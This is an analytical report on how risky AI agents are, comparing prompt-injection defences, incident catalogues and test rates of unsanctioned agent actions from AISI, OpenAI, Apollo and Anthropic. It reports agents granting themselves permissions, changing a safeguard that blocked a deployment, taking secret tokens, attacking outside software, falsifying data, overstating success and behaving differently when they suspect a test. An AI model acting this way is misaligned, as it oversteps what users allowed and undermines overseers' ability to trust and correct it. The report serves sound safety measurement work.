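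None of these rates measures how often the filters interfered with legitimate work. The research described by Help Net Security does report such interference. PromptGuard, a detector that throws out any email or document it flags as suspicious, protected an agent running the small model Qwen3-4B very well under one type of attack, but the agent completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks. Throwing out a document removes whatever the user needed from it along with the attacker's sentence.

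The researchers' own method, PIPETTE, blocked slightly fewer attacks in that comparison. It trains the agent to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request, so the agent can still use a document while ignoring any text an attacker planted in it. The retrained model completed 64.95% of the tasks that contained no attack, up from 61.86% before retraining. Standard attacks on such agents worked less than 0.5% of the time, but attackers who revised their text over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 especially vulnerable tasks. PIPETTE lowers the attack success rate by changing the model, so it doesn't replace limits on what the agent can do.

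The 16.19% would also be a poor forecast for an office, because every task in that measurement included an attack. An office agent might meet one hostile page in every 100,000 it reads, so it would lose little by throwing those out. False alarms would matter more. If a filter wrongly rejected one harmless page in 1,000, the agent would lose about 100 good pages over the same reading. A rival could also disrupt a company by deliberately sending documents that set off the filter, which could stop the agent from working even if it never obeyed an instruction in them.

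### How low is low enough?

One argument for deploying agents is that tests give attackers advantages they usually lack in practice. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know how the target has set up its agent, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. If an agent rarely meets an attack, usually resists it and can't do much damage when it fails, the remaining risk may be smaller than many risks that companies already accept. Banks, for instance, issue payment cards knowing that some customers will lose money to fraud.

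Detection helps less when an attacker spreads attempts across many companies. If an attacker sent one email to each of 10,000 companies and 0.5% of their agents obeyed, about 50 agents would take an injected action, though no company would have seen more than one attempt. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* calls prompt injection "far from a solved problem", and PYMNTS reports that Anthropic considers even a 1% success rate a meaningful risk.

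Willison (2026) takes the stricter view in discussing an email agent running Opus 4.6 that kept its secret through 6,000 attempts to extract it. He accepts that training has made attacks much harder, but still advises against using an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage. His caution is reasonable because, even if all the attempts had been independent and equally good, 6,000 failures would be compatible with a success rate of about one in 2,000, and a new kind of attack could succeed more often.

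No finite number of failed attacks can prove that an agent's attack success rate is zero, so a rule that forbids deployment until it is zero would be impossible to verify. A company can, however, make sure that the agent has no way to carry out a particular action. The stricter view is therefore right about irreversible harm, but it supports removing permissions more than it supports banning agents. Maria can reasonably accept a small chance that her assistant files an email in the wrong folder, but she shouldn't accept the same chance that it pays a stranger's invoice when she could keep the power to approve new payees for herself.

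## What incident catalogues count

Estimates of Maria's risk depend on inputs that nobody has measured well, such as the share of emails that are hostile. Counting AI agents' past failures seems more direct, and several organisations now publish catalogues of them. One lists 44 cases, and another lists 698 from only five months. The gap is weak evidence of how dangerous agents are, because the catalogues drew on different sources and had different rules about what to count.

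### How to read a catalogue

Incident catalogues include only the cases that reach their compilers. The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on submissions and draws heavily on the news, so it tends to miss technical failures too minor to interest a journalist. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with AIAAIC, another public catalogue of AI incidents and controversies. AIAAIC had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the AIID had 16, but only six were in both. Of these 30 different incidents, 24 appeared in only one set. Some of the 24 may be in the other catalogue under a different title, but neither catalogue is likely to be close to complete.

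The definition of an agent also varies. Wang and colleagues include systems whose users take part in every step, and one of their opening examples is the Bing chatbot that told a journalist in 2023 that it loved him. The largest category in AIMultiple's catalogue is defamation and fabrication, which covers invented accusations and fake legal citations. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page includes an espionage campaign that a Chinese state-linked group reportedly used Claude Code to carry out for the most part. This was ordinary misuse, because the agent was working for the people who controlled it. These choices are reasonable for a general catalogue, but a reader interested in agents that delete databases can't use a total that also includes chatbot conversations and espionage.

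A careful search can still miss many qualifying incidents. Wang and colleagues searched 3,754 records from the two catalogues for agent products, tags and words in titles, and ended up with 695 incidents. They then checked a random sample of 280 records that the search had left out and found 23 that qualified. If the sample is typical, the search missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of those it should have found.

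Some catalogues use a language model for much of the work of sorting cases. The OECD's monitor groups news articles and adds AI-generated summaries, and some of its labels are doubtful. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) describes flaws that Capsule Security found in agent platforms from Microsoft and Salesforce. The entry treats them as direct harm, although its summary names no victim. The OECD's *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025) labels one article as describing actual harm and another on the same subject, from TechCrunch, as describing something that could plausibly lead to harm. The OECD's *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* (2026) even classifies a general report on security breaches as a hazard. The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's information as its official view.

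Human sorting has limits too. In Enkrypt AI's registry, described in *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), one curator made or settled the initial labels, and a second person reviewed all 487 records. The reviewer could see the existing labels, so the review could catch mistakes but can't show how often two people would independently agree.

A famous case can enter a catalogue many times unless someone merges the reports. The AIID groups reports by incident, so it lists the espionage campaign once, with 34 reports. Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicates among 602 candidates, leaving 487 records. Catalogues also use one another's data. MIT's incident tracker runs a language model over the AIID's reports, and the security company Cyera drew on both the AIID and the OECD. The AIID, the OECD and Cyera all include the PocketOS deletion, but these are not three independent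 confirmations of it.

Counting demonstrations together with real harm can badly distort a total. Of Enkrypt's 487 records, 184 (38%) involve harm to a real party. These include 179 of the 202 attacks seen in the wild and failures without an adversary (89%), but only 5 of the 285 disclosed vulnerabilities and research demonstrations (2%). The 38% therefore mostly reflects how much researchers publish. Kumar and colleagues also looked at the 336 records in which a generative AI system took the action. A single research site was the first source for 75 of them, and excluding those raises the share with real harm from 24% to 31%.

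The table below compares six catalogues. The AIID and the OECD's monitor cover all kinds of AI, while Enkrypt's registry covers incidents involving agents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists agents that deliberately acted against their users' intentions. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected posts from X for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London research organisation. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) sorted public reports for Cyera, which sells data-security products.

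| Catalogue | Source of reports | What qualifies | Who or what sorts the cases | Duplicates | Harm and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submitted public reports | Publicly reported failures of any kind of AI | Curators, with optional extra labels | Groups reports by incident | Separated only in optional labels |
| OECD monitor | News articles | Incidents and hazards from any kind of AI | Software, with AI-generated summaries | Groups articles by event | Separate labels, not always reliable |
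| METR | Its own evaluations, public documents and AI companies | An agent clearly acted against its user's intention | METR, with language models for searching and grading | Lists individual incidents | Scores overreach and deception, not harm |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues for CLTR | Posts on X with an image or a chat link | A score of at least 5 out of 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour | Claude Opus 4.6 | Merges similar posts and checks 14 viral cases by hand | Tries to exclude experiments; scores harm separately |
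| Halamish and Tokarev for Cyera | Other catalogues, research, the press and practitioners | Relevance to businesses; the headline count has no attacker | Claude Opus 4.7, then people | Clusters similar records | Headline count covers harm in production systems |
| Kumar and colleagues for Enkrypt | 17 kinds of public source | An agent-related event with a source and a supporting quotation | A curator and a second reviewer | Merges records by hand | Records real harm separately |

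### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

CLTR's study is an attempt to find the cases that journalists miss. People often post screenshots when an AI does something alarming, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues treated these posts as evidence. They narrowed them down in four steps:

1. They collected 3,391,950 posts from X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Each post mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting either deception or a reaction such as shock, and had an image or a link to a chat.
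2. A cheap language model removed the posts that were clearly irrelevant. Its instructions were to keep borderline cases, and it kept 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post, including any images, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

The search selected 183,420 posts that seemed to be about AI misbehaving, and 698 of them, about 0.4%, passed a stricter check. This percentage doesn't measure how often agents misbehave, because people rarely post screenshots of agents completing routine tasks correctly, and the search looked only for apparent misbehavior. The paper's abstract describes the posts as transcripts, which can make them sound like a sample of ordinary conversations, but an attached image may not even be a transcript.

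The count of 698 also depends heavily on the threshold score. No incident scored 9, and only one scored 8, the Matplotlib agent's attack on Scott Shambaugh. Another 29 scored 7 and 152 scored 6. The remaining 516, or 74%, scored 5, the lowest score that counted, so a threshold of 6 would have left 182 incidents. A score of 5 means that a screenshot or transcript clearly shows what looks like misalignment or concealment and that an innocent explanation is less likely, but that the evidence is partial, the behaviour is fairly minor or there are doubts about credibility.

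To test the scoring, two people rated 52 posts on the same scale. Their agreement was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against the two reviewers' consensus, which the researchers note is higher than the agreement between the humans. This comparison favors the model because a consensus is usually less erratic than one person's ratings, and so easier to agree with. The researchers also chose Opus 4.6 from nine models because it did best on these same posts.

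A test this small can't rule out a low rate of false alarms either. The researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of every behaviour they had identified, whereas only about one in 200 of the screened posts qualified. If Opus 4.6 wrongly gave a qualifying score to just one irrelevant post in 1,000, about 180 of the 895 reports would be false. A more informative check would be to take a random sample of the 895 and ask the people who posted them for their logs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest contacting the people behind the reports when the use of the data calls for it.

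### The rise from 65 to 319 incidents a month

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month of their study and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. The rise is far too large to be due to chance, but its statistical significance doesn't show what caused it.

The researchers compared the rise in incidents with two measures of complaints about AI on X. Posts that passed the first screening grew 1.7 times, from about 31,200 to 53,400, and posts that mentioned AI along with a negative reaction grew 1.3 times. A general increase in complaints therefore can't explain the rise in incidents alone.

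The missing comparison is with the use of agents. The number of complaints about AI is a poor substitute, because it includes complaints about chatbots that can't delete anything. If people switched from chatbots to agents, destructive actions could multiply while the number of complaints barely changed. The answer also depends heavily on how much the use of agents grew:

| Growth in agent use between the two months | Change in reported incidents per unit of use |
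|---|---|
| 2 times | Up about 2.5 times |
| 5 times | Almost none |
| 10 times | Down by about half |

Shaffer Shane and colleagues give no figure for this growth, so readers can't tell which row is closest. They note that several new agents, including OpenClaw, came out during the study, and they accept that wider use, more capable models and changes in what people report could all have contributed to the rise in incidents. Their claim that the method can still track changes in prevalence is too strong. Without a measure of use, the rise could have happened whether agents became more reliable, became less reliable or stayed the same.

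Publicity may also have contributed. Shambaugh's dispute with the Matplotlib agent, Summer Yue's deleted inbox and Grigorev's lost course platform all date from February 2026, which falls largely in the final month. The researchers counted each viral case once, but people who read about these cases may be more likely to post screenshots of their own agents' mistakes. More reporting would fit the rise in the share of screened posts with credible evidence, from 0.2% to 0.6%, just as well as a change in the models would.

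Cyera's collection shows a similar pattern. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a jump in December, which they attribute to companies letting agents work unattended. That is plausible, but they also have no measure of agent use to compare their count with.

### Objections to the word "scheming"

Shaffer Shane and colleagues define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the developer or user intends. Their 698 incidents are "scheming-related", a category that also includes misalignment without concealment and concealment without misalignment. This is broader than most readers would expect, since they would take "scheming" to involve both a hidden aim and a plan. One of the paper's charts labels the incidents "AI misalignment incidents", which is less dramatic and fits the data better.

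Many of the cases could be ordinary mistakes. The paper's examples of harm include the accidents involving Grigorev's course platform and the wiped Antigravity drive, both of which can be explained without a hidden goal.

The researchers reply that they told the scoring model to assume a mundane error in doubtful cases, so these should fall below the threshold. But they concede that limited ability may better explain the database deletions and some other serious harms. They call the line between following instructions badly and pursuing different goals "inherently blurred". This is a fair concession, and it makes the case for the word in their title much weaker.

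Some cases also depend on what an AI later wrote about itself. In one example of "power seeking", an AI recommended a design that would keep it in a central role, then admitted to a "control bias" when the user confronted it. This evidence has the same weakness as the PocketOS confession. Shaffer Shane and colleagues advise extra caution about cases that rest on reasoning traces, and at least as much caution is warranted for these admissions.

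Other cases provide better evidence because readers can judge what the agent did without trusting its explanation. A Gemini agent changed a settings file to give itself permission to edit a code repository. Another, restricted to planning, reportedly started a second agent that could make the changes. If the screenshots are genuine, both agents got around limits they had met, which is good evidence that deployed agents sometimes evade restrictions, but not that they conceal it.

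Screenshots can be fake. The researchers told their model to filter out jokes, scams and promotional posts, but they admit that some false reports may remain. They compare their data to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which lets patients report suspected reactions to medicines. Such reports are useful for deciding what to investigate, even when many turn out to have another cause. The comparison supports using the study as a source of leads, but not as a measure of how often incidents happen, just as Yellow Card reports alone can't show how many patients react badly to a drug.

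### METR's most interesting cases

METR's list is much shorter, and its cases generally come from people with better access to the agents. Of its 44 incidents, 18 come from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents and 2 from AI companies that shared them anonymously. METR (2026) scores each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded the scope its user intended) and deceptiveness (what it did to avoid detection or hide evidence). In 25 of the 44, the agent showed both to some degree.

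That is 57% of the list, but the list doesn't show how common deception is among misbehaving agents. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its evaluations to be cheating, and included only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Suppose 10 of 100 cheating solutions involved deception, and a reviewer who finds deception interesting chose 18 cases, including all 10. Deception would then appear in 56% of the chosen cases but only 10% of the cheating solutions.

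METR's list also doesn't record how much agents were used, so it can't show how often they misbehave. METR doesn't claim to provide a rate, and the list works well as a collection of examples to study.

The 24 public cases have a different bias. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of them, including 13 about a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, and an OpenAI blog post supplied the other three. This is probably because Anthropic published more cases in enough detail for METR to include them. The counts therefore aren't good evidence that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's, or that Google's never do.

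The companies also had some control over what METR could publish. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, they could withdraw without public notice until they approved the release of their information, and they could redact or anonymise non-public details. METR says it stands by its conclusions, but two anonymous cases are little evidence of how many others the companies knew of.

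In five of the 44 incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. METR found none in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. This finding covers only the listed incidents and may be out of date. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* still gave the total as 44, which suggests that METR hadn't added the July attack. By October 2026, METR was warning that AI systems had started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

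### The share due to prompt injection

For Cyera's catalogue, Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and verified 344 cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of these (55%), an AI system caused harm in a company's production systems and there was no attacker. Halamish and Tokarev don't explain what happened in the other 156 cases, which could include stolen passwords or people misusing a chatbot, so prompt injection could account for anything from zero to 45% of the 344 cases.

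The count is also imprecise. Its three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 cases, which add up to 218 instead of 188. Some cases may belong to two categories, but the article doesn't mention this. The text gives 65 deletions and 19 cases of financial harm, while the chart gives 69 and 10. Claude Opus 4.7 cleaned and grouped the reports before people reviewed them, and Halamish and Tokarev don't describe how anyone ruled out an attacker. Some examples aren't clearly actions by an agent, such as the exposure of Sears customers' records through a publicly accessible database or interface. Cyera also has a commercial interest in persuading companies that defences against outside attackers aren't enough. The article is reasonable evidence that many businesses have reported damage without an attacker, but the 55% figure is rough.

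Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) give a much clearer breakdown in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They built ROGUE-AI, a system that finds reports of agent incidents and recreates them offline. Their catalogue covers events first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 in which an agent used a tool and either did harm or achieved an attacker's goal.

They found 253 such reports and checked each against the most detailed public source available. They corrected 76 records and found two that the sources contradicted. In one, the headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. They had 199 cases left after removing those that were unverified or didn't fit their rules.

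Kumar and colleagues don't report how many cases in Enkrypt's registry involved prompt injection, but their breakdown gives an upper limit. In 81 records, a generative AI system took the action and a real party suffered harm. Of these, 34 had no adversary, so prompt injection can account for at most the other 47.

| Cases counted | Total | No attacker | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halamish and Tokarev, verified business cases | 344 | At least 188 (55%) | At most 156 (45%) |
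| Kumar and colleagues, real harm from generative agents | 81 | 34 (42%) | At most 47 (58%) |
| Wang, Alam and colleagues, all eligible incidents | 199 | 90 (45%) | 82 (41%) |
| Wang, Alam and colleagues, demonstrations on real products | 89 | 1 (1%) | 76 (85%) |
| Wang, Alam and colleagues, harm in the wild | 72 | 62 (86%) | 2 (3%) |

The last three rows come from the same catalogue, so differences in how the researchers searched can't explain the gap between 85% and 3%. Security researchers look for ways to attack products, and prompt injection is one of their main methods. People who lose a database to a careless agent report a completely different kind of case. Anyone who combines the two groups gets 41%, a figure that describes neither. (The 199 also include 28 cases from developers' evaluations and 10 attack campaigns from threat reports, which together account for the remaining four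 injections.)

How each catalogue treats misuse helps explain why Enkrypt's figures differ so much from ROGUE-AI's. Enkrypt's class for attacks in the wild includes misuse, while ROGUE-AI excludes cases with a malicious owner. Including such cases lowers the share of incidents without an attacker, even if prompt injection is equally rare. Filtering by class can also miss relevant cases. One Enkrypt record, which sounds very much like the Cline case, describes an exposed release token that somebody used to publish an unauthorised package. It is marked as real harm but filed under responsible disclosure, so a search limited to attacks in the wild would leave it out.

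The share of incidents that involve an attacker also depends on the period a catalogue covers. In ROGUE-AI's catalogue, incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 in 2025 to 59 in the first ten months of 2026, while those without one rose from 13 to 77. The share with an attacker therefore fell from 79% to 43%.

The figure of 2 in 72 is the best available estimate for harm in ordinary use, but it is uncertain because language models labelled the cases. When another model relabelled the 72 without seeing the first results, its answers differed in six cases on whether an attacker was involved. Even if all six were prompt injections, the share would rise only to 11%. One of the researchers checked 30 cases from the whole catalogue and agreed with every label.

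Some cases are hard to classify even when people agree on the facts. CLTR's study describes an agent that sent tokens worth about $270,000 to a stranger who had asked for much less, and attributes this to social engineering. ROGUE-AI's catalogue lists what appears to be the same transfer, valued at $441,000, and attributes it to a token amount in the wrong unit. Both explanations could be partly right, since the agent may have believed the stranger and also got the amount wrong.

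A bigger problem is that "no attacker" usually means nobody reported one, so without the agent's logs a catalogue may record an injected action as a rogue one. ROGUE-AI's replications reduce this concern for some cases by showing that an ordinary hazard is enough to cause the damage. In its version of the Replit incident, where the agent's test suite shared a database with the live site, current models wiped the live records in about half of the runs. They wiped nothing in 15 runs with a separate test database. This makes it credible that the incident involved no attacker, but a replication can't prove what happened on Replit's servers.

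These shares also don't measure how much damage prompt injection caused. In Enkrypt's registry, a malware campaign gets one record however many people it affects, and so does an incident in which one person loses files. Kumar and colleagues left financial losses out of their analysis because too few sources reported them. If prompt injection caused two of 72 incidents, but one of those emptied thousands of bank accounts, it could account for most of the money lost. The catalogues support the claim that prompt injection is rare among known cases of harm, but they can't be used to determine its share of the total damage.

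## How often agents take unauthorised actions without an attacker

Wang, Alam and colleagues catalogued 72 cases of harm in ordinary use, and in 62 of them the agent went wrong without an attacker. Those 62 cases can't be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many uneventful runs took place alongside them. A few tests and company reviews do record uneventful runs. Their rates range from less than one in a million to well over half, largely because their tasks, permissions and models differ widely.

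### The AISI runs

In the incident at AISI, agents took unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, an unusually complete count. AISI traces only one of those runs to GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest of the behaviour to Mythos 5, so Mythos 5 must account for the other nine.

With counts this small, luck matters a lot. A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well. For a share *p* of *n* runs, with z = 1.96, its two ends are:

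(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

When no events occur, the upper bound on the true rate is simpler to calculate. If the true rate is *r*, the chance that *n* independent runs all pass without an event is (1 − r)^n. The upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 divided by *n*.

| Model | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share | Range compatible with the result |
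|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.5–14.5% |
| The other five models together | 0 of 44 | 0% | Up to about 7% |

Mythos 5 looks worse than Sol. If the two had the same rate and the runs were independent, a result at least this unfavourable to Mythos 5 would happen less than 2% of the time.

The zero for the other five models is weak evidence about any one of them, because they averaged fewer than nine runs each. Even nine runs without an unauthorised action are compatible with a true rate of up to 28%, higher than the share for Mythos 5. The 7% bound applies only to the five models as a group.

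### Why these ranges are misleading

Both formulas assume that the runs were independent, but they weren't, because later agents reused what earlier ones had left on GitHub. For example, OpenAI (2026) reports that Sol reused a GitHub token, a kind of digital key, that another company's agent had left where anyone could read it. In the same run, the only Sol run that counted, Sol also took the unsanctioned step of using a public tunnelling service to put a server containing attack code on the open internet. It doesn't seem to have needed the token for that, so the run might have counted anyway.

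Because of this overlap, 43 runs contain less information than 43 separate experiments. If they contained only as much as 20, the range for Mythos 5 would widen to 9–43%. Even that range is calculated as if the rate were fixed, but it may have changed during the test. Later agents could reuse other agents' accounts, but the first agent to search GitHub had none to reuse, so a batch of ten runs might have produced a lower rate than a batch of 122.

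The number of events also depends on what counts as unsanctioned. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't cover what they could do on the internet. AISI counted Sol's actions because they involved real outside accounts and services and weren't necessary for the task. That rule is sensible, but there is no evidence that any outside machine ever contacted Sol's server. Someone who counted only attempts to deceive or attack outsiders might therefore leave the run out, which would reduce Sol's rate to zero.

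Detection is probably the strongest part of the AISI count. Staff reviewed all the runs with automated scans and expert reading, so they are unlikely to have missed many serious actions. The count's weakness is its very unusual conditions, and AISI accepts that it can't yet say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

Adding more runs doesn't necessarily make the overall rate more informative. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes a later AISI test in which two OpenAI models made 24 runs on a simulated company network without internet access, so the agents could not affect anyone outside it. Adding these runs to the 122 would lower the overall rate from 8.2% to 6.8%, even though no agent had behaved better.

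### Simulated attacks on outside software

AISI has since built a test that can reproduce the behaviour without endangering anyone. The agent attempts a difficult cybersecurity task after earlier attempts have failed, and somebody seems to have left internet access on by accident. The internet is simulated, and other language models write the results of all the agent's tool calls. The test measures how often the agent attacks outside software to get what it needs.

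Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the cybersecurity filters. Sol's 6.3% falls inside the 0.5–14.5% range from the live runs, but that range is so wide that the agreement means little.

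OpenAI's safety report for Astra gives a different result from AISI's test. Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions didn't say whether the internet was in bounds. The interval around this figure is about 9.5–15%, so chance can't explain the gap between 12% and 29.2%. A stricter definition is also an unlikely explanation, because the 29.2% figure is the one for completed attacks. The two figures probably come from different prompts or versions of the model, and neither should be taken as the definitive rate for Astra.

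When AISI changed the instructions to rule out using the internet more explicitly, Astra attacked in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%, with a range of about 0.1–1.4%), a thirtyfold drop. Clear limits are therefore worth writing, but anyone who needs certainty also needs software that blocks the connection.

It isn't always clear whether Astra's attacks were unauthorised, either. It tried to ask for permission in 81% of the runs that OpenAI describes, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A yes-or-no count doesn't distinguish an agent that asks and gets a vague answer from one that never asks, although the first might well have stopped if a person had said no.

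The main objection to these results is that Astra often suspected the environment was fake, and sometimes spotted real mistakes in it. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nobody can get hurt, its attack rate in the simulation overstates the danger outside it. But an agent can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated while it published a malicious package on the real internet.

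Anthropic has tried to measure the same tendency by recreating parts of its own incidents. In one exercise where the only solution was outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

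Anthropic also reran its real incidents from points partway through. In one incident, an internal research model had stopped after working out that it was inside a real company's systems. In most reruns of that incident, the model kept attacking. It may have stopped the first time by chance, so a single well-behaved run is weak evidence of how a model usually behaves in that situation.

### How the setting changes the rate

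Several teams measured how often Sol oversteps, so its results can show how much the choice of test matters. AISI found cheating, meaning prohibited or out-of-scope actions taken to complete a task, in all of its cybersecurity evaluations. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the figure for Sol as 12.6%. Most of the other figures below come from OpenAI.

| Situation | What counts as overstepping | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
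|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed coding tasks from OpenAI's staff | A serious action that the user would strongly object to | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| A second model has refused a risky command | Retrying the command or getting round the refusal | 5% | 0% |
| AISI's simulated internet | Completing an attack on outside software | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Office tasks, with rules on when to ask the user | A harmful outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase | 8.0% | 3.0% |
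| AISI's cybersecurity evaluations | Attempting to cheat | 12.6% | No figure |
| Office tasks, without those rules | A harmful outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Very hard hacking tasks with a decoy nearby | Making a substantial attack on the decoy | 55.4% | 0% |
| A warning or access error blocks the task | Looking for another way to do it | 64% | 19% |

Sol's highest rate, 64%, is more than 400 times its lowest, 0.135%. The higher rate comes from mostly low-stakes situations in which testers put a barrier in the agent's way, and the lower one comes from a broad sample of programming work in which most tasks probably gave the agent little reason to take unauthorised actions. Quoting either figure as Sol's general rate of misbehaviour would be a serious mistake.

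Astra did better than Sol in every OpenAI test in the table but much worse in AISI's simulation. OpenAI concludes that Astra is better aligned. Some of the evidence is good, because OpenAI built the tests involving refusals and warnings after it had finished training Astra, so the model couldn't have trained on them. But AISI's result shows that the improvement doesn't hold everywhere. Astra may have done worse there because a more capable model can finish attacks that a weaker one would have to abandon, in which case the completion rate reflects skill as well as willingness. Publishing the rate of attempted attacks alongside the rate of completed ones would help to separate the two.

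The office tasks are the closest to what most people do with an agent. The agent works with email, messaging, sales and project-management software, and the testers make mistakes easy by giving it ambiguous requests, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task has a safe solution. Maria's assistant could make the same kind of mistake when choosing between two attachments, even without an attacker.

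Rules on when to ask the user cut Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. The rules barely changed Astra's rate of data leaks, which went from 4.3% to 4.5%. An agent can identify a purchase and ask first, but the rules don't help if it sends the wrong file without detecting the mistake. All these rates come from tasks that OpenAI deliberately made hard, so they don't imply that 3% of an office's ordinary tasks would go wrong.

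#### What a rate of zero is worth

Several of Astra's results are zero, which is more reassuring the more runs there were. After 100 runs with no unauthorised actions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and after 1,000 it could be as high as 0.3%. OpenAI rightly warns that the zero in the decoy test doesn't prove that Astra would respect every limit.

Even thousands of clean runs aren't always good evidence. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and sabotage, gave Astra a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. The upper bound on the falsification rate with that prompt is about 0.015%.

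But in Apollo's tests Astra often mentioned that it might be under evaluation, in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo therefore thinks the low rates aren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. The statistical bound accounts only for chance, so it can't show whether an agent would behave the same way when it detected no sign of a test.

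### Replaying ordinary coding work

The lowest nonzero rates in the table come from OpenAI's replay of 54,218 programming tasks that its staff had previously given to its Codex agent. Astra and Sol each produced a new last turn for every task. OpenAI simulated the tools and had a monitor grade the results, as in its earlier comparison of Sol with GPT-5.5.

The monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. Allowing for chance, the rate is about 0.045–0.09% of tasks for Astra and 0.11–0.17% for Sol, so the difference is too large to be luck. Less serious misbehaviour, such as overstating how well a job went, was flagged in 13.62% of Astra's tasks and 19.46% of Sol's. Astra therefore oversteps in about one task in 1,600 if only serious misbehaviour counts, and in about one in seven if less serious misbehaviour counts too.

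The serious cases resemble everyday overreach. In one, a user asked Astra to find out why an app was sending duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, a user asked for an emergency change to go live from an unreviewed version of the code. When a safeguard blocked this, Astra changed the safeguard. The user had arguably asked for the result but not for that method, and a different grader might have accepted it.

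The main doubt about this improvement is that the monitor may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than Sol's. It relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found in separate tests that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. To explain the whole fall from 73 flags to 34, the monitor would have to be less than half as good at catching Astra's misbehaviour as Sol's. That seems unlikely, but even a smaller gap would make the improvement look bigger than it was.

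Astra's reasoning also showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The simulation was fairly realistic. When another model had to pick the real ending from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

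OpenAI's 0.063% figure comes from replaying single turns, while AISI's results come from whole runs, which explains some of the difference between them. Willison reproduces a timeline of the worst AISI run that covers 34.5 hours. If a long session contained 100 independent turns, each with a 0.063% chance of a serious flag, the chance of at least one serious flag would be about 6%.

Misbehaviour that a developer describes as very rare can also be a daily problem for a large customer. If 1,000 programmers each gave an agent ten tasks a day, a rate of 0.063% would mean about six serious flags daily. That figure isn't a reliable forecast for other companies, because OpenAI warns that its own staff's work differs from that of outside customers.

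### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic searched for actual break-ins rather than simulated ones. Its July search covered only cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. A later, wider search added training runs, subagent logs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. For this search, Anthropic first scanned for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, then had Claude examine the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the scan. It found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

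The four incidents consist of seven runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of them. Depending on the denominator, the same few runs give very different rates:

| Events | Exposure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 runs disclosed in July | 141,000 transcripts in the first search | 1 in 23,500 |
| 7 runs | 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 7 runs | 481 million transcripts in the wider search | 1 in 69 million |

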